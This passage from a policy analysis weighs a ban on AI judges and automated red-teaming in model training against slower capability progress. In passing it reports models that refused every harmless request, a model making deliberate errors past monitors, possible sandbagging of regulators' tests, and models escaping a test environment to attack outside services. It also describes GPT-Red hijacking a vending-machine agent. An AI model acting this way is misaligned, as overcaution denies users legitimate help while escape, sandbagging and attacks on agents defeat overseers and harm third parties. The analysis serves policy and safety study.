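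The risk of a leak grows with the number of people. If each person has an independent chance q of leaking something dangerous in a year, whether deliberately or through a stolen password, the chance of at least one leak among n people is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 5% for 50 people and 39% for 500. We don't know q, but it would be lower for vetted specialists than for contractors hired in a hurry. Limiting hours would increase the risk because more people would have to share the same work.

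Developers could keep most testers away from the most dangerous material. People without clearance could attack the safeguards using harmless stand-ins, such as a request for a secret code word, while a small group tested real biological or chemical questions in a secure room. Developers already have to limit testing to a small group for some subjects. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models because much of the knowledge needed to judge advice on nuclear weapons is classified, and recruiting more contractors could not replace the agency's experts.

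Close monitoring would also help catch leaks, but workers may resent it. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers accusations that Scale AI spied on people who train AI. Monitoring could discourage testers from seeking help if they suspect their employer will read what they tell a counselor or colleague.

Automated red-teaming has its own security risks. A leak by one human tester might expose a few techniques, which the developer could then try to block, but a criminal who stole an automated attacker like GPT-Red could keep producing new ones.

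## Would slower capability progress make up for weaker safety training?

Slower capability progress could make up for weaker safety training if a ban slowed dangerous abilities a great deal and damaged safety training only a little. A middle or broad ban might well do the opposite. It would remove AI judges from safety training, where developers have few substitutes, but still let researchers use AI to write code and run experiments, which probably speeds up capability research more than AI judges do. Nobody has measured either effect, so the answer depends heavily on how dangerous the next few generations of models will be.

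### The case for slowing down

Safety training affects how a model uses its abilities, which matters less when the abilities are modest. For example, a model that can't find flaws in a bank's software can't exploit them to steal money, however weak its safety training is.

Limited ability seems to be much of the reason recent models have not done more harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's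 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's own argument also starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models may be better at this than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

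A supporter of a ban can therefore argue that rapid progress undermines the main protection, while weaker safety training undermines a secondary one. An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. They warn that such incidents will become more likely and more harmful if automated research improves models faster than developers improve their monitoring. They also worry about biology, because defenses against an engineered virus could take much longer to build than the virus.

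AI feedback contributes to capability progress. When an AI judge applies an expert's rubric to a legal memo, it helps train a more capable model, so a rule against AI judges would slow some of this training. The rule would also prevent models from learning AI judges' errors.

A rough way to weigh the two effects is to multiply them:

yearly risk = P(a model is able to cause a catastrophe) × P(it causes one, if it is able)

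Slower progress lowers the first probability, and weaker safety training raises the second. To use invented figures, if a ban raised the second from 2% to 3%, the first would have to fall by a third, such as from 30% to 20%, to keep the risk the same. The formula covers only a single year. A delay postpones the arrival of dangerous models, so it reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time, for instance to improve safeguards or prepare for epidemics.

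### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

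Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

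Outside data are mixed. According to Fist and Khan, the independent index kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that looking only at public models can hide the change, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

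Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

If a ban removed AI's whole contribution to the acceleration, Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. In a year, it would make as much progress as in 14.4 months at the old rate. Without the ban, that progress would take 7.2 months, so the delay after a year would be almost five months. The delay would be about two months if the current speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, and about six months if it were 3.

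A middle or broad ban would remove much less than this, because neither would stop researchers from using AI to write code, plan experiments or analyze results. A model by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to show how much less. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The model treats a developer's overall progress as the product of its training compute and the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add together. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than two to double the total:

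required speed-up = 2 + (growth from compute / growth from algorithms)

Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. A threefold speed-up would take nine times as much effective labor if that computing power stayed fixed. Cotra's estimate is roughly ten times, after allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

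If losing AI judges reduced researchers' effective labor by a fifth, the same arithmetic implies that algorithmic progress would slow by about 11%, since √0.8 is about 0.89, and overall progress by 8% or 9%. A year's work would take thirteen months. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an earlier estimate in which speeding up one task also had a smaller effect on the whole. Engineers worked 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress was only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

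The loss of a fifth is only an illustration, and the true effect could be larger. AI judges save labor and also supply scores that some kinds of training need. Developers were already using them before October 2025, so a ban could push progress below the old rate.

The case for acting soon does not depend on the exact multiple. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of overall progress that AI plausibly caused. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

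### Does safety training depend more on AI judges?

Opponents of a ban argue that it would slow progress on safety more than progress on capability. Ordinary code can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but not whether a reply to a suicidal teenager is kind and careful. Under a middle ban, training in mathematics and programming could therefore continue at full speed while training in harmlessness and honesty had to wait for human feedback.

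The pattern of recent progress gives this argument some support. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated on three measures of ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The fastest recent gains therefore seem to be in the fields where developers need AI judges least.

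But much capability training now needs judgment as well. No fixed test can determine whether a business plan is sound, so developers pay experts to write rubrics and have AI judges apply them. Some safety training, however, can use programmatic checks. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, goals such as making an agent delete a directory or post a secret key to a website, both of which ordinary code can detect. A middle ban would stop developers from training on GPT-Red's attacks, but they could still automatically score an agent's resistance to human-written ones.

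The size of the imbalance depends on how much of each kind of training uses AI judges, which developers don't publish. Suppose AI judges supply 80% of the scores in safety training and 30% in capability training, and people can replace one in ten of the scores that a ban removes. Safety training would then keep 28% of its scores and capability training would keep 73%. If AI judges instead supplied 70% of the scores in capability training, it would keep only 37%, and most of the gap would disappear.

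Developers could also narrow the gap by assigning their human raters to safety first, and a law could require them to. In OpenAI's comparison of human ratings with AI-graded rules, safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. If the share is similarly small elsewhere, a developer could have people rate all its safety data for a modest part of its budget. Prioritizing safety would help less with prompt injection, where developers need many new attacks as well as ratings.

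The kind of progress a ban would spare matters as much as the amount. Progress would continue in programming, which is the basis of both hacking and AI research, but would slow in fields such as medical advice and teaching. The ban would therefore slow the wrong abilities for a legislator who feared automated AI research.

### How developers would respond

Of the likely responses, increased refusal has the most direct experimental support. OpenAI's first attempt at training on human safety ratings accidentally produced a model that refused every harmless request. A developer short of human labels would be more likely to repeat this mistake and might accept the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their announcement of GPT-Red that a model can appear safer by refusing more or becoming less capable. Refusing is also an easy way to pass a safety test that doesn't measure helpfulness.

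The evidence that developers would shrink their safety datasets is indirect. Human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels, and capability teams want the same experts. A rich company could afford to keep its datasets large, but it would probably drop rare languages and specialist subjects first, since those labels are the hardest to buy.

Developers would also rely more on filters and monitors that act after training, which they already use and none of the three kinds of ban would forbid. A purpose-built filter would need human labels under a middle ban, but a general-purpose model can monitor another model by following written instructions. Filters work best on harms that are easy to recognize, such as a request for a nerve agent. They are less reliable against a model that hides what it is doing, as OpenAI found when Astra made deliberate errors.

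Developers might release fewer models, because human testing takes longer. Fist and Khan observe that AI companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A longer wait would protect the public from some misuse but would not prevent incidents inside the company, such as the one in July. It would also widen the gap in abilities between a few companies and everyone else, which Fist and Khan consider a danger in itself.

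Moving work abroad is the most speculative response. Developers could move AI feedback fairly easily because judging answers takes so little computing power. A foreign subsidiary could use an AI to rate a million answers, then send back a file of labels for training at home. To prevent this, a law would have to cover imported labels, and inspectors would find these as hard to recognize as labels from a contractor who secretly uses a chatbot.

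### Competitors and open-weight models

A national ban would not bind foreign developers. If they are six months behind and keep their pace, domestic developers would lose most of their lead in the first year if the ban slowed them by five months of progress a year, or all of it in about six years if the ban slowed them by one month a year. Foreign developers who learn by copying the leaders would also slow down, so the lead would probably shrink more slowly than these figures suggest.

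An international agreement could cover more developers, but each would need to believe that the others were complying. *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia, is summarized in *Import AI 468* by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a party to any such agreement. In the model, two firms compete to develop a technology, and the further they take it, the more likely a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm is unsure whether the other is rational and would stop if its rival did, or would never stop.

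When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

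The model has only two firms, and both know how the danger grows, while real developers disagree about that. Still, its emphasis on monitoring counts against basing an agreement on a ban on AI feedback, because a firm can see roughly how large a rival's data centers are, but not whether a person or a chatbot chose one answer over another. Fist and Khan recommend developing technology to verify AI agreements. They also recommend extending the US lead, which could be hard to combine with asking US companies to hold back.

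Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so much of the relevant training takes place outside any company a regulator can watch. Clark reports on Locus, a system from the startup Intology that has an AI agent improve open-weight models without human help. With more than 4,000 hours on a high-end chip, Locus scored 51.6% on an extended version of a benchmark for this work, beating the human baseline. At an assumed $3 an hour, 4,000 hours would cost $12,000, which many small groups could afford. A ban would be very difficult to enforce against them.

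Safety training is also less durable in an open-weight model, because users can train it away. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, Thinking Machines, another AI startup, retrained copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them. It found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did. Refusal training therefore matters less in an open-weight model than in a closed one, and limits on dangerous abilities matter more. Honest users of open-weight agents would still suffer if the agents became easier to hijack.

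### OpenAI's safety flywheel

OpenAI argues that AI can improve safety in the same self-reinforcing way that it improves capabilities. In the GPT-Red announcement, Wallace and colleagues call this a "flywheel for safety", in which today's attacker makes the next model more resistant and that model gives the next attacker better practice. If they are right, a middle ban would stop a process that improves with every generation, and the resulting loss in safety would grow each year.

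The first few turns fit the description, since attacks have succeeded less often with each release. But this is evidence only of resistance to attack, and OpenAI also hopes to make future models more "aligned, and trustworthy". A model that resists a malicious email may still be dishonest with its developer.

A critic can also object that the safety flywheel depends on the capability flywheel. GPT-Red and the defenders it trained against started as strong reasoning models, so the process relied on earlier capability training. OpenAI also built the exercises from its existing capability tasks, and GPT-Red gets new exercises as production models learn new kinds of work. The stated hope in the technical paper is to "keep pace with expanding model capabilities", so capability progress creates part of the problem that the safety flywheel solves.

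The exercises also reward defenders for finishing their original tasks, so safety training gives them practice at ordinary work. This may add little capability, since OpenAI reports no effect on GPT-5.6's general abilities. The attacker is more clearly dangerous. GPT-Red broke into the live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and canceled another customer's order. A stolen copy could do the same to other companies' agents.

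The objection does not show that safety training must wait for more capable models. During GPT-Red's training, defenders became more resistant through practice, without a new generation of frontier model. To test this further, a developer could freeze its models' capabilities and let attackers and defenders keep training against each other. If resistance kept improving for months, this kind of safety work could continue during a pause on capabilities. The critics would be right that the flywheel depends on stronger models if resistance soon leveled off. OpenAI has not published such a test.

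AI can help with safety research more broadly. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. A middle ban would allow AI to do this research, but if the AI discovered a better way for an AI judge to train a model, the developer couldn't use that method.

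### Five possible rules

A rule with a safety exemption would forbid AI-written labels, scores and attacks in capability training but allow them in safety training. A logging rule would allow them in both, but developers would have to record every use of AI to label, score or attack, and a named employee would have to approve the results before the developer trained on them. The table compares these two rules with a broad ban, a middle ban and a waiting period for new models.

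| Rule | Safety work that survives | How a developer could abuse it | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | Human feedback and attacks, programmatic checks, monitoring after release | Accept labels that contractors got from chatbots; do little testing | Supervised workplaces; records of who tested what |
| Middle ban | The same, plus AI attacks and audits on finished models | Call each training version "finished", test it with AI, and have staff copy the attacks for training | Trace labels to the people who made them; compare test attacks with later training data |
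| Safety exemption | Nearly all current work | Describe capability training as safety training | Measure abilities before and after each exempt run |
| Waiting period | Nearly all work with older models; work with the newest one if the rule allows it | Split a large advance into several small ones; give capability research a safety label | Logs of who used the new model and for what |
| Logging with human sign-off | All current work | Approve results unread; leave runs out of the log | Have independent people judge a random sample again; compare logs with computing records |

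Of the three rules that restrict AI feedback by its use, the safety exemption would preserve the most safety work, but it depends on telling safety work from capability work. An AI judge that penalizes a coding agent for faking its test results makes the agent both more honest and better at programming. Regulators could judge a training run by its effect instead of its stated purpose, and might exempt any run that left scores on a set of capability tests within an agreed margin, as OpenAI reports for its GPT-Red training. Developers would then have a reason to make a model do badly on those tests, so regulators would need to keep some of them secret.

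Human sign-off can easily become a formality. An employee who reads 300 of 100,000 AI labels, at five minutes each, needs 25 hours. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong, but that could still leave almost 1,000 bad ones. A small share of flawed data can do a lot of damage, as happened with OpenAI's overcautious model. Reviewers would therefore need to separately check the labels on refusals, rare languages and other sensitive subjects, and also test the trained model.

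Logging would not slow capability progress much, and forecasters expect only modest delays from waiting periods. Someone who wants a large slowdown would do better to restrict capability work directly and leave AI judges available for safety. Fist and Khan similarly suggest that, if the danger becomes serious enough, policymakers set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and encourage companies to move people and computing power to safety work and practical applications. A cap on computing power would need an exemption for safety, because training an attacker like GPT-Red takes so much of it.
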